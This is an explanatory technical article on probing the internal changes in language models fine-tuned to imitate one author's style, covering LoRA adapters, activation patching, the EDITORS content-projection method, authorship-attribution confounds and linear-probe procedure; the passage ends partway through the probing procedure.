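# Probing what changes inside a language model fine-tuned to imitate a writing style

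## How a model is fine-tuned on one person's writing

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A company first trains it on writing by millions of people. Anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a smaller body of text. If all of that text comes from one person, the model's output starts to resemble that person's writing.

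Anyone can judge how closely the model's writing resembles the author's, but the change inside the network is harder to find because it is spread across millions of numbers, hardly any of which mean anything alone. Researchers look for it by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's internal states, and by altering those states to see how the output changes. With both methods, they compare the model before it trains on the author's text (the base model) with the same model afterwards (the tuned model). Few researchers have done this with a model tuned on a single author, so much of the evidence comes from related models, such as those that identify authors or those tuned to follow instructions.

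### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token. In a model such as Meta's Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B), each with two blocks.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the block copies to the current position. Several copies of this process, called heads, run in parallel, and an output matrix combines their results. The block therefore has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. The multilayer perceptron (MLP)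 block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Llama models also use a third matrix.

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer turns the incoming hidden states h into h″ like this:

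h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the text so far is "The rain had stopped", the final hidden state at "stopped" must contain the information the model uses to choose between a full stop, a comma and a semicolon. That choice is partly a matter of style, so a search for style starts with these hidden states.

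### Training on the author's text

The simplest recipe feeds the model the author's prose as it stands. At each token the training program checks what probability the model gave to the token the author really wrote, and adjusts the weights to raise it. For a text of T tokens the quantity to bring down is

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t).

This formula has no term for style. It gives the model as much credit for predicting a recurring character's name as for predicting the author's commas, so the training itself does not separate style from subject matter.

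Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used this simple method in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*. Their system, StyleTunedLM, is old for this field, but later work still uses it as a baseline. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on each of ten authors, from Samuel Richardson to George Orwell, making three passes over 256-token excerpts and holding out whole books for testing.

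Other studies put a tag, a paraphrase or a request before the author's words in the training data. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, trained one model on five nineteenth-century novelists and began each sentence with a tag for its author. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, built a rewriting system called InMyStyle. Three small helper models paraphrased each paragraph of one scientist's papers into machine-sounding prose, and an adapter then learned to turn the paraphrase back into the original, with the loss counted only on the scientist's words. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of one author at a time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study,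 describes the training format. Each example contains a request for an excerpt of a certain length, with a description of its content and the author's name, followed by the real excerpt.

| Study | Base model | Training text | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Books by one author per model, ten authors | LoRA, rank not stated |
| Rezaei and colleagues | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Sentences by five novelists, from a set of 115,471 | All 1.4 billion weights, or LoRA with 3.1 million |
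| Chakravorty | Qwen2.5, four sizes from 0.5B to 7B | 1,242 pairs from 414 paragraphs by one scientist | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | GPT-4o | Complete works, one author per model, 30 authors | Whatever OpenAI's tuning service changes |

An adapter trained on bare prose has learned to act on bare prose, but a model trained on tagged or paired text may show the effects of fine-tuning only when its input has the same format. A comparison with the base model that uses text in a different format could therefore miss most of the effect.

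### The low-rank update

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves its user with a complete new model to store for each author. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which most style tuning now uses. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the tuned model is identical to the base model before the first training step. The full set of corrections from one training run is called an adapter.

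Each attention matrix in Llama-2-7B is 4096 × 4096, so it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At r = 8, A and B hold 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, about 0.4% of the original. An adapter for the query and value matrices in all 32 layers would need 64 such pairs, or about 4.2 million numbers, compared with about seven billion in the whole model. Rank 8 is a common choice. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses it with α = 16 in its main experiments, so the correction is added at twice its raw size.

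The rank r limits how the correction to a single matrix can change that matrix's output. A reduces the input vector x to r numbers, and B uses them as weights in a sum of its r columns. At rank 8, the correction therefore depends on only eight numbers computed from x, and it can change the output only within the eight dimensions that B's columns span.

A very low rank is enough for some tasks. When Hu and colleagues corrected the query and value matrices of GPT-3, rank 1 did about as well as rank 64. It scored 73.4% against 73.5% at turning questions into database queries, and 91.3% against 91.4% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They did not expect this to hold for every task, and noted that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from the one the model was first trained on.

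There is little evidence on where a personal style falls between those cases. Rezaei and colleagues trained the same model with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, then had a classifier guess the author of each generated sentence. Among the sentences where the classifier was confident, it named the intended novelist for 82% of those from full fine-tuning and 73% of those from LoRA. LoRA did worst on Twain and Melville. This suggests that LoRA's small update loses some of the style, though they tried only one LoRA configuration.

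A rank-8 adapter can move the model's hidden states in more than eight dimensions, because the rank limit applies to each matrix separately and an adapter corrects dozens of them, each with its own B. A correction to a query or key matrix affects the residual stream only indirectly, by changing which earlier positions the attention block copies from, and the copied vectors can point in any direction. The frozen layers above then process the altered vectors nonlinearly.

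A two-dimensional example shows how a low-rank update can change later states in more dimensions than its rank. Suppose an update adds the same vector, (1, 1), to the hidden state of every token, which is a change of rank one. The next step, as in many MLP blocks, replaces negative numbers with zero. For a token whose state was (−2, 0.5), the output was (0, 0.5) and is now (0, 1.5), a change of (0, 1). For a token at (0.5, −2), the output changes by (1, 0). Across the two tokens, the one-dimensional change has become two-dimensional. This can happen many times in a model with thousands of dimensions and 32 layers, so the number of dimensions in which a tuned model's states have moved has to be measured.

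### Patching, ablation and steering

Three interventions come up again and again in work of this kind. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. In the standard form, which *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes, the experimenter runs one model on two inputs that differ in a controlled way, replaces the residual stream at one layer of the second run with that of the first, and checks whether the first run's output comes back. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) writes the effect as the change in some output measure L:

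ΔL = L(x | a set to a_patch) − L(x)

Here x is the input, a is the internal state and a_patch is the copy that replaces it. The same operation works between a base model and its tuned version because their hidden states have the same shape.

In the earlier example, "The rain had stopped", suppose the base model gives a semicolon a probability of 5% and a model tuned on an author who uses many semicolons gives it 30% (the numbers are invented). The experimenter runs the base model but swaps in the tuned model's hidden state at "stopped" after layer 20, and the probability rises to 25%. The patching effect is 20 of the 25 points separating the models, so most of what produces the extra semicolon is already present in that one vector. A patch after the final layer would necessarily restore nearly all of the difference, since only the output matrix remains, so experimenters usually patch each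 layer in turn to find where the effect begins.

In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures what the model then does. If the tuned model's 30% fell to 10% when one attention head's output was set to its average, much of the 30% would depend on that head. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a study by Nie and colleagues of models that slip into the wrong language. They found neurons that were active for German during an English task, and switching those neurons off restored the English.

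Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model writes. The vector usually comes from a difference between two conditions. Here it could be the tuned model's hidden state minus the base model's at the same layer, each averaged over a few hundred passages. If adding that vector makes the base model start using semicolons often, the vector can produce at least this part of the style.

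### Whether the imitation worked

Training on any text changes a model's weights, and therefore its hidden states. A difference between the base model and the tuned model is evidence about an author's style only once someone has shown that the tuned model writes like that author. There are several ways to check this, and their results differ often enough that the choice of method matters.

Held-out likelihood takes the least work to measure. The researcher computes the loss on text by the author that the model did not train on, and usually reports it as perplexity, the exponential of the loss; lower is better. Liu and colleagues report that perplexity fell by an average of 7.0% across their ten authors and by 13.6% for Richardson, whose eighteenth-century English is the furthest from modern usage. But perplexity can stay nearly the same while the writing changes a great deal. When they trained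 on 5%, 35%, 70% and 100% of 80,000 tokens, average perplexity hardly moved between 35% and 100% (12.68 and 12.72), while the share of generated passages that a classifier assigned to the right author rose from 44% to 88%. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since making three passes over a larger corpus also means more training steps.

That classifier is an example of authorship attribution, the most common measure. A separate model learns from genuine text to tell the authors apart, then attributes each generated passage to one of them. StyleTunedLM scored 87.9% on this test. The same base model scored 69.3% with five excerpts from the author in its prompt, and ten excerpts did no better. The chat version of Llama-2, prompted with little more than the author's name, scored 26.3%.

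A classifier can use any clue that identifies an author, including names and subject matter. Rezaei and colleagues found that their classifier relied on words such as "Oliver" for Dickens, "Bennet" for Austen and "whale" for Melville. Liu and colleagues masked personal names in the training loss and concluded that this had little effect on style. But in their author-by-author results, on prompts designed to draw out names, accuracy averages about 91% without the masking and 70% with it, and for Orwell it drops from 98% to 16%. Either the masked models had learned less of the style, or the classifier had been relying on names.

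A fine-tuned model can also score well by copying its training text. Wang, Lau and colleagues repeated the StyleTunedLM method on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and scored its output with six attribution classifiers. The fine-tuned model reached a style similarity of 53.4, against 23.9 for GPT-4 working from a prompt. But its output also overlapped more with the author's training text, scoring 40.4 against GPT-4's 4.4 on a measure that counts shared runs of up to four words. An attribution score is therefore hard to interpret without an overlap score.

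Chakrabarty and colleagues showed readers pairs of excerpts imitating the same well-known author, one by a model and one by a writer with a graduate degree in creative writing, and asked which came closer. When the models were only prompted, the ratio of the odds that expert readers chose the model's excerpt to the odds that they chose the human's was 0.16. After GPT-4o was tuned on individual authors, the ratio rose to 8.16. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only 3% of the tuned ones. This is the best evidence that tuning can capture a style, but the tuned models can't be probed because OpenAI's service returns text without the hidden states.

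InMyStyle reports only weak evidence that its fine-tuned models captured their author's style. Chakravorty tested four model sizes on 219 held-out pairs, and all of them scored between 0.689 and 0.695 on a composite measure of quality. The part of that score meant to capture authorship was 0.51 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and measures of sentence length and punctuation barely changed. Five AI models rated the rewrites as less machine-like than the paraphrases (5.34 against 6.85 on a ten-point scale), but they weren't asked whether the rewrites resembled the author's writing. Chakravorty thinks the adapters mostly make the text more natural and recover little of the personal style. Even a high authorship score would not have shown that the models had learned that style, because the classifier was trained to distinguish the scientist's paragraphs from machine paraphrases, not from other scientists'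 writing. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from tuning, since there was no untuned baseline. A probe that found a clear difference inside one of these adapters might well be detecting a shift toward less machine-like text rather than the scientist's style.

### Examples in the prompt instead of training

The alternative to fine-tuning is to put samples of the author's writing in the prompt, without changing the weights. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, with more than 40,000 generations per model. The test used emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts by 400 ordinary people. The researchers gave each of six models five samples by one person and a summary of what to write, then compared the output with what that person had written.

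How well the models imitated a writer depended heavily on the genre. A verification model, trained to decide whether two texts share an author, accepted about 95% to 97% of the imitations for news and email, 50% to 66% for forum posts, and only 17% to 21% for blogs. The news figure overstates how well the models imitated style. Given only the summary and no writing samples, they scored 93% to 94% on news, so the verifier was mostly responding to content. On blogs, adding samples roughly doubled the rate from 8–10%. Going from two samples to ten changed little. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

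Comparing these results with StyleTunedLM's 87.9% doesn't show that tuning solves the problem, because Liu and colleagues used far more text, and it came from famous novelists whose work was probably already in the base model's training data. Wang, Tripto and colleagues left fine-tuning out partly because ordinary users supply too few samples for it, and StyleTunedLM's corpus-size test supports that reasoning. With 5% of the data, about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy was 11%, when guessing among ten authors would give 10%. Five blog posts of some 300 words each come to fewer than 4,000 tokens. More text doesn't guarantee success either, since the scientist's 414 training paragraphs averaged roughly 290 words, or about 120,000 words in total.

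## An author's style, as distinct from the author's subjects

The training loss rewards matching an author's subjects as much as matching the author's style, so a difference between the base model and the tuned model may have little to do with style. Anyone looking for style inside a tuned model first needs a definition of style that excludes subject matter.

Wang, Lau and colleagues give one in the paper that introduces EDITORS, their method for fine-tuning on style while holding back content. They describe each author a by two probability distributions. The content distribution C_a covers what the author tends to write about. The expression distribution S_a(t | c) gives the probability that the author, with some content c to convey, writes the passage t. This second distribution is the author's style. Readers see only finished passages, whose distribution mixes the two (the paper has an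 integral where this has a sum):

T_a(t) = Σ_c C_a(c) · S_a(t | c)

In a made-up example, two authors both use an exclamation mark in 10% of their sentences about quarrels and 1% of their sentences about landscape, so their styles are identical in this respect. The first author writes 80% of their sentences about quarrels and the second writes 20%, with the rest about landscape. Exclamation marks then appear in 8.2% of the first author's sentences and 2.8% of the second's. A probe could tell the two apart by punctuation alone, and a researcher could easily mistake this difference in subject for a difference in style.

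The same is true of real text. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023; revised September 2026), a survey, describes a study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek newspaper writers. Four of the ten common function words they examined (words like "and" or "of") varied with topic, although most people would expect such words to be unrelated to it.

To use the definition, a researcher has to decide how much detail counts as content. If c is only "a group works together to survive after getting stranded", then the number of castaways and their quarrels are part of the expression. If c lists every fact in the passage, only wording and arrangement are left. Wang, Lau and colleagues use lists of facts when they look for content inside the model and one-sentence summaries when they test imitation, so "style" covers more in their imitation tests. A corpus also contains no evidence of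 how its author would have expressed content the author never wrote about, so nobody can check a tuned model's Austen-style account of a submarine against one by Austen.

### Four hard cases

A favourite subject belongs to C_a. Whales help anyone to identify Melville, but a model that mentions whales hasn't thereby learned how Melville writes.

A recurring metaphor is harder to classify as style or subject. If an essayist writing about grief keeps comparing it to weather, the comparison is part of the style. But it uses words like "storm" and "fog", which also appear in writing about actual weather, so a method that removes weather vocabulary as content will also remove the metaphor.

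Genre conventions count as expression, since they concern how a story is told, but they don't distinguish an author from others in the genre. They also make one author write in several ways. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modelled 40,000 authors from Reddit, Wikipedia, mailing lists and books. They represented each document as a vector meant to capture its style, then fitted one to seven clusters to each author's vectors. One cluster fitted best for only 21% of author models, while two to four fitted best for 61%. In books, their model was worst at recognising authors from the opening and closing passages and best just before the middle. They attributed this to the conventions of beginning and ending a story.

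Some of those clusters may reflect subjects rather than styles, since accuracy fell when Yadav and colleagues tested on Reddit authors' posts in communities left out of training. Still, the result matters for anyone who tunes a model on one person's letters and essays together, because a single vector averaged over both may not describe either.

Marcus Aurelius wrote the *Meditations* in Greek, so the wording of any English edition is the translator's. This matters in practice, because the book also appears in experiments on what fine-tuning changes inside a model. With g for the Greek text, the style of the English text has two stages:

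S(t | c) = Σ_g S_translator(t | g) · S_Marcus(g | c)

An author's habits, such as giving himself short commands, can survive translation, but English punctuation and the choice between "soul" and "mind" come from the translator. Wang reports a result by Rybicki that is part of the evidence that such habits survive. When a standard measure based on the frequencies of common words is applied to translated literature, it usually identifies the original author and fails to identify the translator.

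Bible translations show that the translator's wording is detectable too. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell two English versions apart, and it was right about 87% of the time even though both covered the same verses. The two findings are compatible because the original is the same in the Bible test and only the translators differ. To attribute something a tuned model has learned to Marcus, a researcher would need to find it with a second translation of his work as well, and show that it is missing with the first translator's version of a different author.

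### Topic, names and memorised text

Liu, Du and colleagues built their Bible experiment to measure how far a classifier relies on content when content gives the answer away. They used RoBERTa-large, a model that reads text and doesn't generate it, and varied the overlap between versions:

α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

Here C is the identity of a chunk of verses and S is the translation it comes from. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation, and I(C; S) is how much knowing the chunk reduces that uncertainty. At α = 0 each chunk appears in only one translation, so content alone determines the label. At α = 1 every chunk appears in every translation, so content gives no information about the label.

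A classifier trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on test data with α = 0 but only 55.3% on test data with α = 1, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly all of its apparent accuracy at recognising style had come from content. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored 87.4% on the α = 0 test data and 86.7% on the α = 1 test data.

An adapter trained on an author's raw text can learn similar shortcuts, and names are the easiest to spot. In the StyleTunedLM study, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito used prompts that lead the model to name a character. Half of the names generated by the model tuned on P. G. Wodehouse also occurred in its training text. Leaving names out of the training loss cut that share to 23%. For the model tuned on Jane Austen, the share fell only from 61% to 45%, probably because the base model's original training data already included Austen's characters.

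Removing names can make an attribution model more accurate. In one experiment Wang reports, a character-level model identified authors with 70% accuracy when they wrote on new topics. Masking proper nouns raised this to 80%, while masking common nouns left it almost unchanged.

Memorised passages are harder to rule out, because the usual precaution of testing on books left out of the fine-tuning data isn't enough. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels. The tuned models then reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, sometimes more than 460 words in a row. Tuning on Virginia Woolf had a similar effect, but tuning on machine-written stories had very little. The likely explanation is that the models had memorised the books in their original training and that fine-tuning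 on real literature made the text accessible again.

When the training author and the test author differed, about 77% of the recovered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Judging by comparisons with unrelated books, chance would account for much less text than was recovered. The models were very large, and smaller ones tend to memorise less.

The same team found that the original Llama-3.1-405B readily reproduced books, that its instruction-tuned version hardly did, and that fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version on Murakami restored most of the recall. If a style study starts with an instruction-tuned model, part of what changes inside it may therefore be restored access to text it had already memorized, rather than something learned from the author.

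### How EDITORS removes content directions

Wang, Lau and colleagues try to block these shortcuts during training. They assume that most of the variation in content lies along a few directions in the model's hidden states, so that an adapter trained without those directions will have to use something else.

GPT-4o mini first restates each training passage as a list of plain, self-contained facts. The prompt keeps names unchanged and rules out figurative language, so metaphor counts as part of the style. A tense exchange in a novel by Edward Phillips Oppenheim becomes statements such as "Forrest said that trouble had already arrived for him."

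Next they train a LoRA adapter on these statements alone, with ordinary next-token prediction. This content adapter never writes anything in the finished system. Its purpose is to reveal which directions in its input it uses. Each of its updates ΔW is a matrix, and singular value decomposition rewrites that matrix as ΔW = UΣVᵀ, which means that for an input x

ΔW x = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · x) u_i

Each term measures how far x points along a unit vector v_i, scales the result by σ_i and adds it along an output vector u_i. The vectors v_i with the largest σ_i are the input directions to which the adapter responds most strongly. Wang, Lau and colleagues take the top k of them as the columns of a matrix V and build a projection that deletes them:

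P = I − VVᵀ

Take a model with two-dimensional states and one content direction, v = (0.6, 0.8). Then

VVᵀ = [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64] and P = [0.64 −0.48; −0.48 0.36],

with a semicolon between rows. A passage with state x = (2, 1) has v · x = 2, so the projection subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Now suppose the author writes in the same way about another subject, and that this moves the state three units along v, to (3.8, 3.4). The projection subtracts 5v = (3, 4) and again leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two passages have become indistinguishable, as they should if v carries only subject matter.

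In the same example, projection can also remove part of the style. Suppose a fondness for semicolons moves the state along s = (1, 0), which isn't at right angles to v. Projection turns s into (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so s loses a fifth of its length. In general, the fraction of the length that remains is sin θ, where θ is the angle between the style direction and the content direction, so nothing remains if the two coincide.

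Finally they train the style adapter on the original passages with the projection switched on, and leave it on afterwards. Each query, key and value matrix then computes

h = (W + ΔW_style) P x

so the frozen weights W lose the content directions as well. The residual stream itself stays intact, and the MLP blocks still receive everything. Even at the largest setting the authors tried, the projection takes 16 of the 4,096 input dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes it a partial removal of content by design.

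### What EDITORS achieved

For attribution, the model reads a passage and outputs the author's name. For this task, the style adapter starts from a warm-up adapter already trained on the original passages without the projection, instead of starting from zero. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out text. StyleDistance is an embedding trained to ignore content, and STAR is an earlier attribution model pretrained on large datasets.

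| Method | News, 50 authors | Blogs, 50 authors | Literature, 30 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 8.0 | 15.4 | 11.7 |
| STAR | 67.3 | 65.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain fine-tuning | 67.3 | 65.3 | 75.7 |
| EDITORS without warm-up | 66.8 | 62.1 | 73.3 |
| EDITORS | 80.4 | 83.8 | 82.3 |

EDITORS clearly performs best, but without the warm-up it does slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, so the projection alone doesn't explain the gain. Training first on full text and then on projected text does help, but it's unclear why. The gain also varies with the base model, from an average of 3.1 points for Phi-4-mini to 19.0 for Gemma2-9B. Some baselines look unreliable. Plain fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B scored 52.5% with ten news authors and 74.4% with fifty, although fifty should be harder. There are no repeated training runs to show how much these figures vary.

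For imitation, the style adapter starts from zero. Wang, Lau and colleagues gave each model a one-sentence summary and an author's name, using 30 literary authors and seven summaries. They measured style and overlap with the training text as before, with style being the percentage of outputs that six classifiers assigned to the intended author. For content, two AI judges rated how well the output followed the summary.

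| Method | Style | Content | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| StyleTunedLM | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS with warm-up | 54.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Four of the six classifiers are EDITORS attribution models, which might favour EDITORS output. The other two are outside style embeddings, which also rank EDITORS above StyleTunedLM but give much lower scores. EDITORS scores 22.7% against StyleTunedLM's 7.8% on one, and 19.5% against 11.1% on the other. Guessing among 30 authors would give 3.3%.

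StyleTunedLM's high overlap score of 47.2 must come mostly from short phrases, because its longest copied run was 51 characters and only 1.1% of its output lay in runs of 25 characters or more from the target author's text. Some of those short phrases will be ones the author habitually uses, so lower overlap could mean less copying or a little less of the author's style.

### Whether the deleted directions carry content

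The results of varying k most directly support the idea that the deleted directions had been pulling the output toward the training text's subjects. As k increased from 4 to 16, the content rating in imitation rose from 54.7 to 69.5 and overlap fell from 29.4 to 25.1, while style scores barely changed.

Wang, Lau and colleagues also tested factual recall. They wrote one question per passage from its restated facts and asked models carrying each adapter to answer. On all four base models they tried, the content adapter did best, which was nearly inevitable because it had trained on those facts. The final style adapter did a little worse than the warm-up adapter, as expected, but the difference is small.

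Neither test rules out the possibility that some of the strongest directions encode plain factual prose. GPT-4o mini restated the facts in short, flat sentences, and an adapter trained on them learns that style along with the facts. A comparison with k random directions, or with directions from an adapter trained on equally plain sentences about unrelated subjects, would help settle this, but the paper reports neither.

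Two variants show that it matters when and where the projection is applied. Applying it to an adapter that had already been trained on full text substantially lowered attribution accuracy. The paper concludes from this that an ordinary adapter stores clues to the author in the same directions as content. Restricting only the adapter's update, while the frozen weights still received the full input, gave smaller gains than EDITORS.

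### Controls for a study of a tuned model

A probe can separate Melville from Austen by detecting subjects such as ships and ballrooms rather than style, so the comparison authors have to write about the same things. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, controlled for topic by drawing texts by different authors from the same online conversation. Wang reports that a model trained without this control scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere and 0.58 when they came from one conversation. The score is the chance that the model rates a same-author pair as more alike than a different-author pair, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For books, the nearest equivalent is a group of authors who share a subject, genre and period, and researchers have assembled a topic-matched corpus from scholarly writing.

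The probe also has to be tested on topics it hasn't seen, using texts by the same author. In a corpus by 21 students, each of whom wrote in six genres on six topics, attribution reached 94% on a held-out topic and 82% on a held-out genre, so a new genre is the harder test. However, topics labelled as new may still overlap with the old ones. On one benchmark for "cross-topic" verification, a model that used only content words scored 0.95 on the same scale as above. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) proposes choosing topics one at a time so that each is as unlike the others as possible. The new texts should also come from the same years as the old ones. Yadav and colleagues found that writers on Reddit and mailing lists became much less recognisable within 24 months, so a probe may fail on later work only because the author's writing has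 changed.

Paraphrases that keep a text's content give a rough measure of how well content alone identifies the author. Wang, Lau and colleagues ran their attribution model on the restated facts and still identified the author 52.8% of the time for news, 33.7% for blogs and 27.2% for literature, compared with 2% to 3% for guessing. Names, subjects and leftover style could all contribute to those figures. A probe on a tuned model should score higher on the original texts than on such restatements before anyone credits it with detecting style. The paraphrasing model can also add its own style, so it's safer to use more than one.

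The last check is for passages that the tuned model copied from the fine-tuning text or, given the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* results, from the author's other books. The length of the longest shared run of words matters more than the number of shared short phrases. Comparing the output with unrelated books shows how much overlap arises by chance, and running the same check on the base model's output shows whether tuning increased the copying. The cleanest test uses an author whose writing was never public, since the base model can't have memorised it.

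### How far style and content can come apart

The Bible experiment gives the strongest evidence for full separation. At α = 1 the classifier still recognised the translation, but verse content became hard to recover from its internal vectors. Liu, Du and colleagues trained a simple linear matcher to pair the same chunk in two translations, and it succeeded more than 70% of the time with vectors from classifiers trained at α = 0 but less than 10% at α = 1. In the Greek newspaper study, using 22 measures chosen for topic neutrality reduced topic classification to chance, while author classification fell only from 96% to 93%. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses separate encoders for style and content to achieve such separation, on the grounds that a single encoder lets topic leak into style.

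These are favourable conditions, though. Bible translators don't choose what to say, and the newspaper study had two writers and two topics. Ordinary authors choose content and wording together. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats the question as open and cites work that found it difficult to transfer stylistic features while preserving content.

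Methods that try to strip out content usually become worse at identifying authors. In the comparison by Wang, Lau and colleagues, StyleDistance identified only 8% of the news authors. Wang describes a benchmark on which no model did well at both finding texts by the same author and remaining independent of content. The best model at finding authors scored 77.6 on that task but only 0.106 for independence, while a model trained with same-conversation pairs scored 45.9 and 0.323.

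Masking content words has mixed effects. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) hides varying proportions of them during training to test how well a model can still recognise authors. But choosing "great" over "terrific" is a matter of style, so hiding content words also removes evidence of style. In Wang's survey, masks tend to help simple frequency models on new topics, while fixed masks tend to hurt learned representations. Proper nouns appear to be the safest words to mask.

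This evidence suggests that a careful study can separate style from content well enough to rule out the crudest shortcuts, but not well enough to delete "content" from a model's states and call the remainder style. A projection like the one in EDITORS may also remove some of the style, so if a probe finds no trace of the author afterward, that doesn't show the style was absent to begin with. A researcher can check for this by adding a known stylistic difference, such as a higher rate of semicolons in otherwise identical passages, and testing whether a probe can still detect it after the same projection.

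## What a probe measures, and how to compare two models with one

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a probe as a separate classifier g trained on the internal states of a model f. The model turns a text x into a state f_l(x) at layer l, and g maps that state to some property z of the text. The model's weights stay frozen while g trains. The probe's score depends on g, on g's training and test texts, on f, and on f's own training data. To show what fine-tuning changed, a comparison between a base model and its tuned version should vary only f and its training data, using the same kind of probe and the same texts for both models.

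In a study of style, z is usually the author and g is usually a linear probe. For two authors, A and B, a linear probe computes

p(A | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of the same length, b is a single number, and σ turns any score into a probability. If w = (2, −1), b = 0.5 and h = (1, 0.5), the score w·h + b is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe gives author A a probability of about 88%. If fine-tuning moves h at right angles to w, however far, the score stays at 2, because only movement along w affects it.

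### The procedure

The researcher runs a fixed set of passages by the author and by comparison authors through both models. None of the passages can come from the fine-tuning data, and both models must receive exactly the same tokens. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reused probes for harmful requests on later versions of the same model, and kept the tokens identical by feeding in raw text without the markers that chat models expect. If the adapter was trained on tagged or paired text, both models need the passages in that format.

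Each passage then has to become one vector. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the hidden state at the last token, where attention can draw on everything earlier. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) averages all of them. Averaging suits style because an author's habits recur throughout a passage, but it can lose information. As Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, point out, the mean can't carry more information about the author than the full set of token vectors, and it ignores their order. (Hidden states already reflect some of the order, since attention mixes in the context.)

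A linear probe gives the same result whether you average the activations before scoring or average the per-token scores afterward. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines the probe as an average of per-token scores, and (1/T) Σ w · h_t equals w · ((1/T) Σ h_t). An attention probe, one of the alternatives in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), learns how much weight to give each token, so it could give most of its weight to semicolons.

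Next comes a separate fit for every layer. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier studies fitted linear probes to the raw states. Tsatsos, among others, standardises the states first, subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training passages and dividing by its standard deviation. This can make the fit better behaved and doesn't change whether a linear boundary exists. The fit itself is a logistic regression that minimises

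loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(y_i | h_i) + α‖w‖²,

where y_i is the true author of passage i. The second term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and α sets its strength. Some restraint is needed because, barring coincidences, a linear boundary in 4,096 dimensions can divide 4,097 points according to any labels at all. A perfect score on a few hundred training passages therefore means nothing.

The score has to come from held-out passages that don't share a source with any training passage. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on a different question, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. It grouped each human original with all the machine texts derived from it, and cross-validation never split a group between training and test data. For a probe that identifies authors, the natural group is a whole book, letter or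 essay. If excerpts from *Emma* are in both the training and the test data, the probe can identify Austen by the name of a village instead of by her style.

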